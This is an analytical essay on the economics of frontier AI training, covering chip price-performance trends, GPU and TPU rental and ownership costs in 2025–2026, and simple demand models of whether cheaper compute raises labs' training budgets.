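# Cheaper AI Chips, Frontier Training Costs and Entry into Frontier AI

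## What a frontier training run costs and what cheaper chips change

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and computing is the largest expense for the companies that develop them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

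Computation gets cheaper every year, yet the leading AI labs spend more on each generation of models. One explanation is that the falling price itself causes the extra spending. When a lab can afford to train a larger model, it does so, its rivals follow, and a newcomer has to spend more than before. But training a model as good as last year's best now costs much less than it did then. The balance between these two effects influences how many developers can compete in frontier AI and how many organisations a regulator has to watch.

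### Chips, operations and runs

An accelerator is a chip for AI calculations, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions that many circuits can do at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known kinds. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, has a peak speed of about a million billion (10^15) FLOP per second.

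A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, which produces a raw model that can predict text, from reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training.

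The final training run is the computation that produces the model a lab releases. Research compute includes that run and the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that come before it, but not the computing used to serve customers. People who quote the cost of a model often mean only the final run, which can be a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Serving customers can also be a minority of a lab's compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

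### The arithmetic of one run

The cost of a final run follows from three quantities:

cost of a run = (operations needed ÷ operations achieved per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A chip always averages less than its peak speed because it sits idle while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run reaches its utilisation.

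A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at an assumed 40% utilisation, does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on these chips therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in a little over three months.

The $2 figure is close to the market price. Epoch AI gives it as the general industry trend for an hour on an H100 and uses a range of $1.50 to $3. The size of the run is also plausible, though perhaps high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them markedly less, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*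 (2026). The largest models may still have used more. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for a regulatory threshold when it backed California's AI safety bill SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP.

The estimated cost depends a good deal on the assumptions. Denain and Wu apply the same formula to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a lot of text, which uses the chips less fully. At 15% utilisation, the 10^26 FLOP run takes 185 million chip-hours and costs $370 million at the same $2 per chip-hour. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, since a chip works roughly twice as fast on numbers with half as many digits.

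In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison reproduced, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Under the example's assumptions, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the note's scale and cost are consistent. Elon Musk's company xAI released a far bigger model, Grok 4, in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though the chip-hours figure rests on rather vague public statements by xAI.

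### Renting, owning and building

A price of $2 an hour is a rental price. A lab that owns its chips can instead calculate a run's amortised cost, which is the value the chips lose during the run plus the cost of electricity. A lab that has no chips and cannot rent them must buy a whole cluster before it can start training.

The three methods can give very different figures for the same run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, and that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to acquire. On average, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on amortisation. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental-based figures to overstate what the leading labs pay, because they mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements.

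The gap between the cost of renting and the cost of owning varies, however. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated $490 million by both methods. But xAI trained the model on its Colossus cluster, which Epoch AI estimates held more than $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. It is therefore fair to say either that Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars or that training it took a $7 billion machine, though xAI could go on to use that machine for other models.

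Cottier and colleagues amortise hardware on the assumption that it loses value as fast as newer chips improve, which leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. Faster progress therefore raises the yearly charge on the cluster that a lab already has, even though it makes the next cluster cheaper.

The amortised cost is the useful figure for judging whether a model will earn back its cost. Cottier and colleagues consider the acquisition cost a better guide to the capital barrier to entry, but that seems right only for a newcomer who has to buy chips. Finishing the 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. At $34,000 each, the H100's price at release, they would cost nearly $1 billion, before servers, networking and buildings. Renting them for the run would cost $140 million. The barrier therefore depends on whether anyone will rent out that much capacity at once.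 The largest sites are too expensive for nearly everyone. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

None of these methods includes staff pay. When Cottier and colleagues added the pay of research staff, including equity, for GPT-4 and three other models, it made up 29% to 49% of total development cost. Halving the price of computing does not halve staff pay.

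### What a lower price changes

If the price of a chip-hour falls from $2 to $1, the lab can train the same model for $70 million, or spend $140 million as before and put 2 × 10^26 FLOP into a better one. If the lower price makes a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP seem worthwhile, the lab will spend $280 million, doubling its training bill even though the price of computing has halved. In practice, the saving comes from chips that do more work per dollar, even though the chips themselves cost more. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. This has the same effect on the formula as a lower price per chip-hour.

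Heim and Pilz name the two sides of this choice in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. As efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect. The performance effect is that a given budget also buys higher performance, for the leaders as much as for anyone else. Efficiency here includes better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed. If better algorithms also halve the operations needed to match the original model's performance, matching it costs $35 million, a quarter of what the first lab paid.

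People who expect the cost of frontier training to rise argue that leading labs will keep choosing larger runs. Better models win customers, and a lab that keeps the savings from cheaper chips falls behind one that reinvests them, so labs spend both the savings and new money on larger runs. On this view, cheaper chips don't make it easier for newcomers to compete with the best labs, because the total cost of competing keeps rising.

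People who stress catching up point to the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Heim and Pilz give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A follower may also save on research because, as Denain and Wu point out, it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the experimentation.

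A developer with a constant budget may easily reach last year's frontier but never the current one, because the current frontier keeps advancing. Whether reaching last year's frontier counts as entry depends on how much customers will pay for the newest capabilities and how soon the developer gets there.

### "While" and "because"

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures fit the cost formula, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the computation per dollar buys a little over five times the compute. Training costs have therefore risen as chips got cheaper, but we can't tell from these figures whether cheaper chips caused the rise. For that, we would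 need to know how much labs would have spent if chip prices hadn't fallen.

Suppose a lab spends $140 million on a run one year and $490 million the next, while the price of a chip-hour drops from $2 to $1.34. At least three different scenarios would produce these figures.

| What the lab would have spent if the price had stayed at $2 | Reason | Effect of the lower price on spending |
|---|---|---|
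| $140 million | A larger run was not worth its cost at $2 | Raised it by $350 million |
| $490 million | Investors supplied a fixed budget and the lab used all of it | None; the lab got about half as much compute again for its money |
| $730 million | The lab needed a little over 5 × 10^26 FLOP to match a rival | Lowered it by $240 million |

Cheap chips made the frontier expensive only in the top row. In the bottom row they made it more affordable than it would otherwise have been, though the lab's bill still more than tripled. If chips stopped improving, spending would level off in the top row but keep rising in the other two for as long as investors or rivals pushed it up.

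Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs as plummeting while usage grows even faster, so that total spending rises, and calls this a "Classic Jevons Paradox". The term comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would cause Britain to use more coal. The facts in the Axios piece show only that costs fell while usage and spending rose. An influx of customers or investors' money could have raised usage and spending even at constant prices. The facts also concern all spending on compute, which can grow with the number of users even if no training run gets bigger.

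In at least one period, the effect of new demand can be partly separated from that of cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips was nearly flat from 2023 to the middle of 2024, and improved sharply only when Nvidia's Blackwell chips became dominant. Yet the computing power that buyers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has since grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. The fastest growth came when chips were hardly getting cheaper, which suggests that new demand caused most of that year's expansion. This is weak evidence about training, because the chips were also used to serve customers, and a single year after a famous product launch may not be typical.

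## How fast compute is getting cheaper, and for whom

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for chip price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chips buys, is an average over nearly everything buyers bought. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the dollars spent on them:

price-performance = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

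The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. In these sums, a chip that sells in large numbers counts for more than a better one that few people buy. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip module without the server around it. Because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per number. An H100 that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16, or about 6 × 10^11 per dollar at its 2025 price of $26,000.

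The average for all chips sold rose from 5.6 × 10^11 per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Fitting a steady growth rate to the twelve quarters gives 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles the average every 1.7 years. But growth was 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and then roughly 100% a year, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from no sales in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Because growth was so uneven, the fitted rate depends on the method, and using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Epoch AI still listed 49% as the current rate in November 2026, but the data stop at the end of 2025.

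Peak speed also doesn't fully predict how a chip performs in use. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. But in serving tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in its *AI inference glossary*, the closely related B300 cost $0.276 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), compared with $0.222 for the older B200. The tests used 8-bit numbers, and the B300's extra speed is mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. A lab that trains in 8 or 16 bits may gain less from the newest chips than the price-performance series suggests.

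### Cost price and sale price

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, last quarter of 2025 | Price that Epoch AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | None | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% | Procurement cost |
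| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% | Procurement cost |

Much of the Google chip's nearly sixfold advantage over an H100 in value for money comes from a difference in the type of price used, shown in the last column. Nvidia's prices include its profit. For Google and Amazon, Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, because they design their chips mainly for their own data centers and did not sell them directly in this period.

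That profit is large. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, so Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. If Nvidia kept its GB300s and valued them at a quarter of the sale price, their score would rise from 2.33 to about 9, well above the TPU's. This is a rough calculation, since the margin on a particular chip may differ from 75%, but it suggests that Google's advantage comes more from avoiding Nvidia's markup than from having a better chip.

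Google's list prices fit the same pattern. The TPU v6e is about as fast as an H100, and according to Spheron, a cloud vendor, it costs outside customers $2.70 an hour on demand. On-demand H100s cost about $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in late 2025, so a customer without a contract got almost none of the sixfold advantage. The TPU price drops to $1.89 with a one-year commitment and $1.22 with a three-year one.

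The average also applies poorly to buyers of the H20 (first row of the table), which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. These buyers got about a third as much computing per dollar as H100 buyers.

### Better chips and thinner margins

A dollar can buy more computing because chips improve or because sellers accept less profit. Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $10,000 and sells it for $40,000. If engineers double the chip's speed at the same cost and price, buyers get twice as much computing per dollar. Google's own chips improve too if the gain comes from a manufacturing process that its suppliers also use. If instead the chip stays the same and competition cuts Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, the price falls to $20,000, and buyers again get twice as much computing per dollar. But Google saves only on the Nvidia chips it buys, because it never paid Nvidia's markup on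 its own chips. A cut in Nvidia's margin therefore gives the most help to developers without their own chips and narrows their disadvantage relative to Google.

However, margins can't keep falling indefinitely. Even if Nvidia gave up its whole markup, its prices would fall by three quarters only once, which equals about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

Nearly all the gain up to the end of 2025 came from better chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a drop of only 13%, even though Nvidia had replaced the chip by then. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

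Competition had begun to lower the effective price for some customers by then. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. They say Nvidia invests in leading labs instead of cutting its prices because price cuts would reduce its margin and alarm its shareholders. Counting an investment as a discount is generous, since Nvidia gets shares in return. The saving also goes to labs in which Nvidia wants a stake, and a developer that needs a few hundred chips has no such bargaining power.

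### What outsiders pay for a TPU

Google now has a serious business selling its AI chips, called TPUs. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three ways for customers to get them: renting them in Google's cloud, buying whole systems for their own data centers, and going through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

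The best-documented customer is Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to buy or rent a million Ironwood (TPU v7) chips. According to Patel and colleagues, it is buying 400,000 of them in finished racks worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. It rents the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for an estimated $1.60 an hour each. Patel and colleagues value the rental contract at $42 billion, enough for about five years of continuous use at that rate.

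Google pays less for its Ironwood chips than outside customers do. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's full cost of owning and running an Ironwood is about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200, while an outside renter's cost is up to about 30% below. The renter therefore pays at least a quarter more than Google. SemiAnalysis' later *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's cost at $1.03 an hour, and its performance ratios imply about $1.21 for an outside lab that buys and runs the chips itself.

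These markups are small compared with Nvidia's. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt, at a gross margin of 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc. Google would then be charging 1.4 times its cost, compared with four times for Nvidia, though Google's cost already includes a substantial profit for Broadcom, which helps design the chips.

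Tests support part of the saving. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that Ironwood delivers up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 at the prices outside customers pay. The advantage shrinks to about 23% when the chips must produce text faster for each user. The tests covered serving a model, which is a different job from training one.

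How much a customer saves by training on TPUs depends on its engineers. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic can reach 40% of a TPU's peak speed, against a typical 30% for Nvidia chips, and would then pay 52% less per useful operation than on a GB300. At 19%, the saving would disappear. Anthropic has former Google engineers who know the chips well, but Google doesn't share its best software tools, and a smaller developer could easily end up near the break-even point. It would also have to negotiate a price, because Google had published no list price for Ironwood when Spheron compared the chips.

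### Rental prices through 2025 and 2026

Many developers rent their chips, and rents have not followed Epoch AI's trend. The prices below are hourly rents for one H100, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Ranges cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | No figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
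| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Rents fell for more than two years as cloud companies competed for customers. Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. But the middle of the price range for one-year rentals then rose from $1.70 per H100-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that needs 69 million H100-hours would have cost $118 million in October and $163 million in March.

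The midpoint of the price range falls from $3.05 to $2.40 over the period in the table. A developer that kept renting H100s on one-year contracts got only 27% more computing per dollar after three years, whereas growth of 49% a year would have more than tripled it.

The increase continued after April. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions with smaller cloud companies in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices are generally a poor guide to what customers pay, because providers rarely change them and customers with contracts negotiate their own. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which draws heavily on the big clouds' prices, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026 and so did not reflect the rise in contract prices.

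Rental prices for newer chips rose faster. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the price of renting a B200 without a contract rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 by late April. By November 28 its implied rental price was $9.52, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). The B200 has roughly two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so $9.52 works out to about $3.80 for an H100's worth of computing, more than the $2.74 an actual H100 rented for in October. These figures are weak evidence because they come from different indexes, but they suggest that the B200 had become the more expensive way to rent computing.

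### Why a better chip need not lower the price

Blackwell did not push H100 rents down, although most observers expected it to. Faster chips limit the rent on older ones only while they are available. If anyone can rent a chip 2.5 times as fast for $4 an hour, nobody will pay more than $1.60 for an H100. Once customers have booked all the faster chips, a developer that needs computing this month has to outbid others for the old ones, and the rent rises until enough bidders give up, however little the chips cost to make.

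SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how demand for AI agents and for image and video generation jumped in early 2026, just as expensive memory chips were delaying new servers. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. AI labs were renewing their contracts for old chips, sometimes at the rates of two or three years earlier, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis, which helps to arrange rentals and sells price data, argued that AI tools earn their users five to ten times what they cost, so rents could climb much further.

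Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens plunged. Falling prices for AI services therefore did not mean that compute was cheap. Phillips attributes the cheap tokens to open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

High rents also give owners a reason to add supply, and by late November the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI data centers, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic returned some chips. But EconoTimes recorded weekly price gains for the B200, H100 and H200 at the end of the month, so the fall was not general. Even $11 an hour is more than twice what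 a B200 rented for in April.

How long a customer can commit affects the price of compute as much as the choice of chip does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual price per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Timing explains part of the gap, because the cheapest contract, between Microsoft and the data center company IREN, dates from November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. But a provider can also borrow more cheaply against five years of guaranteed income, and it passes some of the savings on to the customer.

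AI labs dominate the market for contracts of four or five years, usually for tens of thousands of chips at a time. A smaller developer that can't commit for that long pays the short-term price. If it does sign a long contract and later needs fewer chips, it still owes the rent. In December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers they no longer needed.

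## When a lab spends more because compute is cheaper

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that when computing gets cheaper, labs spend more on training rather than training the same model as before and keeping the savings. He published the essay in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released strong models that cost little to train and many commentators had concluded that AI labs would soon need fewer chips.

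According to Amodei, a model's capability rises fairly smoothly as a lab spends more on training. Gains in efficiency, which he says come from new generations of hardware as well as better algorithms, make each level of capability cost less. If an improvement doubles what a dollar of training achieves, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. But he argues that a smarter model is worth so much that labs spend the entire saving on training one.

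The essay contains two different predictions about a lab's training bill when compute gets cheaper. In one passage, efficiency gains typically cause companies to spend "more, not less" on training, so a lower price raises the bill. In another, labs train smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", so the bill stays as planned and the lab gets more compute.

The two predictions are easy to confuse because Amodei also expects training budgets to keep growing every year. If they do, the lab spends more while compute gets cheaper under either prediction, but the lower price causes the increase only under the first.

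### The best size for a training run

The reason Amodei gives, that smarter models are extremely valuable, doesn't settle which prediction is right. A little algebra shows what would. Suppose a lab buys an amount of compute C at price p and expects the resulting model to earn V(C). It chooses C to make V(C) − pC as large as possible, so it keeps adding compute until one more unit would earn only what it costs:

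V′(C) = p

Here V′(C) is the value of one more unit of compute. When the price p falls, the lab buys more. Whether it also spends more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

The elasticity depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value. Three formulas for V cover the possibilities.

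**Power.** Let V = A × C^b, with b between 0 and 1. Each doubling of compute multiplies the model's value by the same factor. The lab's best choice is C = (Ab/p)^(1/(1−b)), and multiplying by p gives its spending:

pC = (Ab)^(1/(1−b)) × p^(−b/(1−b))

The exponent on p is negative, so spending rises whenever the price falls. At b = 0.5, spending is proportional to 1/p, so halving the price doubles spending.

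**Logarithmic.** Let V = A × ln(C), so each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value instead of multiplying it. The best choice is C = A/p, so the lab spends pC = A whatever the price of compute.

**Saturating.** Let V = A × (1 − C^(−g)), with g above zero. Value approaches a ceiling of A, and each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. Spending is then

pC = (Ag)^(1/(1+g)) × p^(g/(1+g))

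The exponent on p is positive, so spending falls when the price falls. At g = 0.5, halving the price cuts spending by about 21%.

The table applies the three formulas to the earlier example, a $140 million run of 10^26 FLOP, after the price of a chip-hour drops from $2 to $1.

| Value of the model | Price elasticity of demand | New run | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, b = 0.5 | 2 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $280 million |
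| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
| Saturating, g = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $111 million |

The lab trains a larger model in every row. Repeating the old run would cost $70 million, so even in the saturating case the lab puts $41 million of its $70 million saving back into training. The fact that labs train bigger models whenever chips improve is therefore not evidence for the power formula.

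The number A, the overall value of AI, raises or lowers the budget in each formula but does not affect the elasticity. The high value of smart models can therefore explain why training budgets are large, but not why cheaper compute would make them larger. In the logarithmic case, a lab that doubles its estimate of AI's value also doubles its spending, whatever chips cost.

The power formula also guarantees that cheaper compute raises spending, because its elasticity, 1/(1−b), is above one for every b in the permitted range. Anyone who builds a model of the AI industry on this formula therefore needs separate evidence for choosing it.

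One way to judge the power formula is to calculate how large b would have to be to explain the growth in training costs. On Epoch AI's trends, these costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chip price-performance 1.49-fold. For cheaper chips alone to cause the whole increase, b would have to be about 0.76, meaning that each doubling of compute makes a model about 69% more valuable, which seems high. Better algorithms also lower the price of capability, and a 2025 essay by Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance about threefold a year. With both gains included, b would only have to be about 0.46, or 37% more value per doubling. At b = 0.3, cheaper chips alone would raise spending by about 19% a year, a small part of the actual rise.

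### Are harder tasks worth more?

Amodei illustrates the curve with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Every tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points, so success rises linearly with the logarithm of cost. If every task is worth the same to customers, the model's value rises the same way. This is the logarithmic case, in which spending doesn't respond to the price of compute.

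Suppose a lab has chosen to spend $10 million on a model that solves 40% of tasks. Spending $20 million would have raised that to 46%, but the lab decided that six percentage points were not worth another $10 million. If the price of compute then halves, $10 million buys a model that solves 46% of tasks, and another $10 million would raise that to 52%. The gain is still six points, so the lab has no new reason to spend more.

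A lab does have a reason to spend more if the tasks between 46% and 52% are worth more than those between 40% and 46%. Amodei hints at this when he writes that another factor of ten in training cost may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. If a model's work becomes twice as valuable with each tenfold increase in compute, b in the power formula is 0.30, and halving the price of compute raises spending by 35%. If the work becomes three times as valuable, b is 0.48 and spending rises by 88%. If it becomes more than ten times as valuable, the formula gives no best budget. Each extra dollar then earns more than the last, so past a certain size the lab should spend every dollar it can get.

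OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a claim of this last kind in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025). He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His claim about value supplies the step missing from Amodei's illustration. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, it would follow the power formula, and if it grows faster, it eventually exceeds any power of compute. But Altman doesn't measure this value, and he is describing the value to society, of which a lab earns only a part.

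The straight line in Amodei's illustration also has to end. If it continued at the same rate, a $10 billion model would solve every coding task on the list, and more compute would add no value on those tasks. The same limit applies to any fixed set of tasks, so labs can keep gaining value from more compute only by moving on to harder tasks that customers will pay for.

Prices in 2026 suggest that some customers will pay more for more capable models. Tunguz reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. However, the most capable models may also cost more to run, and chips were scarce that summer, so the higher prices may not be entirely a premium for solving harder problems.

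### Labs that spend all they can raise

Amodei adds that only a company's financial resources limit how much of the efficiency gain it puts into training. If a lab already spends everything it can raise, a lower price lets it buy more compute for the same total. So if models are as valuable as Altman believes, and labs are short of money rather than reasons to spend, Amodei's prediction of the "same huge cost" fits.

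Cheaper compute may still loosen the limit by making a lab more profitable. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A lab with such margins can spend the difference on training. At a cost of $13 million per megawatt, the difference is $37 million. If the cost halves and revenue stays the same, the difference grows to $43.5 million, which leaves 18% more for training.

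A less profitable lab gains proportionally more from the same fall in cost. If its revenue is $16 million per megawatt, its surplus rises from $3 million to $9.5 million. But if labs compete by passing the saving on to customers, revenue per megawatt falls, the surplus per unit of computing doesn't grow, and the training budget grows only if customers buy enough extra computing.

Uncertainty about revenue also limits what a lab can spend. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab has to reserve data centers a year or two before it needs them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If the company had bet on that growth continuing and committed to $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027, it would have gone bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion. A lab in this position has to decide how large a commitment it could survive. Cheaper chips let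 it buy more compute for the same amount of money, but they don't make it safer to commit to spending more.

In the same interview, Amodei described a more moderate spending rule than in his essay. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. Raising that share to 70% would make its training run only 1.4 times as large. Because returns are logarithmic, he said, the company might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He expects labs to settle on a middling share for training, well away from both 5% and 95%. He also expects training runs to stop growing so quickly eventually, since the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year and no economy can grow that fast.

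If labs keep spending a steady share of revenue on training, cheaper compute raises their training budgets only if cheaper AI services increase total revenue. That depends on how elastic customers' demand is.

### The Jevons paradox and computing's share of GDP

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded to DeepSeek's models by invoking the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total use. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI agreed that spending on AI compute would rise, but considered the paradox a poor reason to expect it. Economists widely dispute that the paradox applies to modern energy markets, where most studies find that efficiency reduces overall energy use. The effect also varies by market. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, whereas better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money.

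For compute, the paradox is also ambiguous. It can mean that labs use more computing as computing gets cheaper, which is true in all three rows of the table above, including the one in which spending falls. It can also mean that labs spend more dollars on computing, which is the claim that matters for the cost of entry.

Epoch AI prefers to use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI gets relatively cheaper. As AI's price falls, its share of total spending rises if this elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. For a product that accounts for a small part of the economy, the elasticity of substitution is nearly the same as the price elasticity of demand. Restating the condition this way doesn't show whether AI meets it, so the essay turns to the history of computers.

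The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. The share of US GDP spent on computers rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. It fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% more than two decades later, even though computing had kept getting cheaper. The share has therefore both risen and fallen while prices were falling.

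Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturation. Once nearly everyone owns a product, a lower price mostly saves them money. People gladly bought a first mobile phone, and many later paid for a smartphone, but a second phone is of little use. This explanation is plausible, but the peak in 2000 also came at the end of an investment boom, so the share would probably have dropped somewhat anyway.

The same thing could happen to AI. If chatbots stayed roughly as good as they were in early 2025, most people would soon have one that met their needs, and halving the compute it required would halve the bill. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this because it may be able to do most kinds of human work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times computing's share at the time, so the market for AI that could replace workers would have a lot of room to grow.

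Epoch AI also notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress, and argues that this directly contradicts the idea that efficiency reduces spending. The increase does show that efficiency doesn't always reduce total spending. But, like the trends in training costs, it can't show what labs would have spent without that progress.

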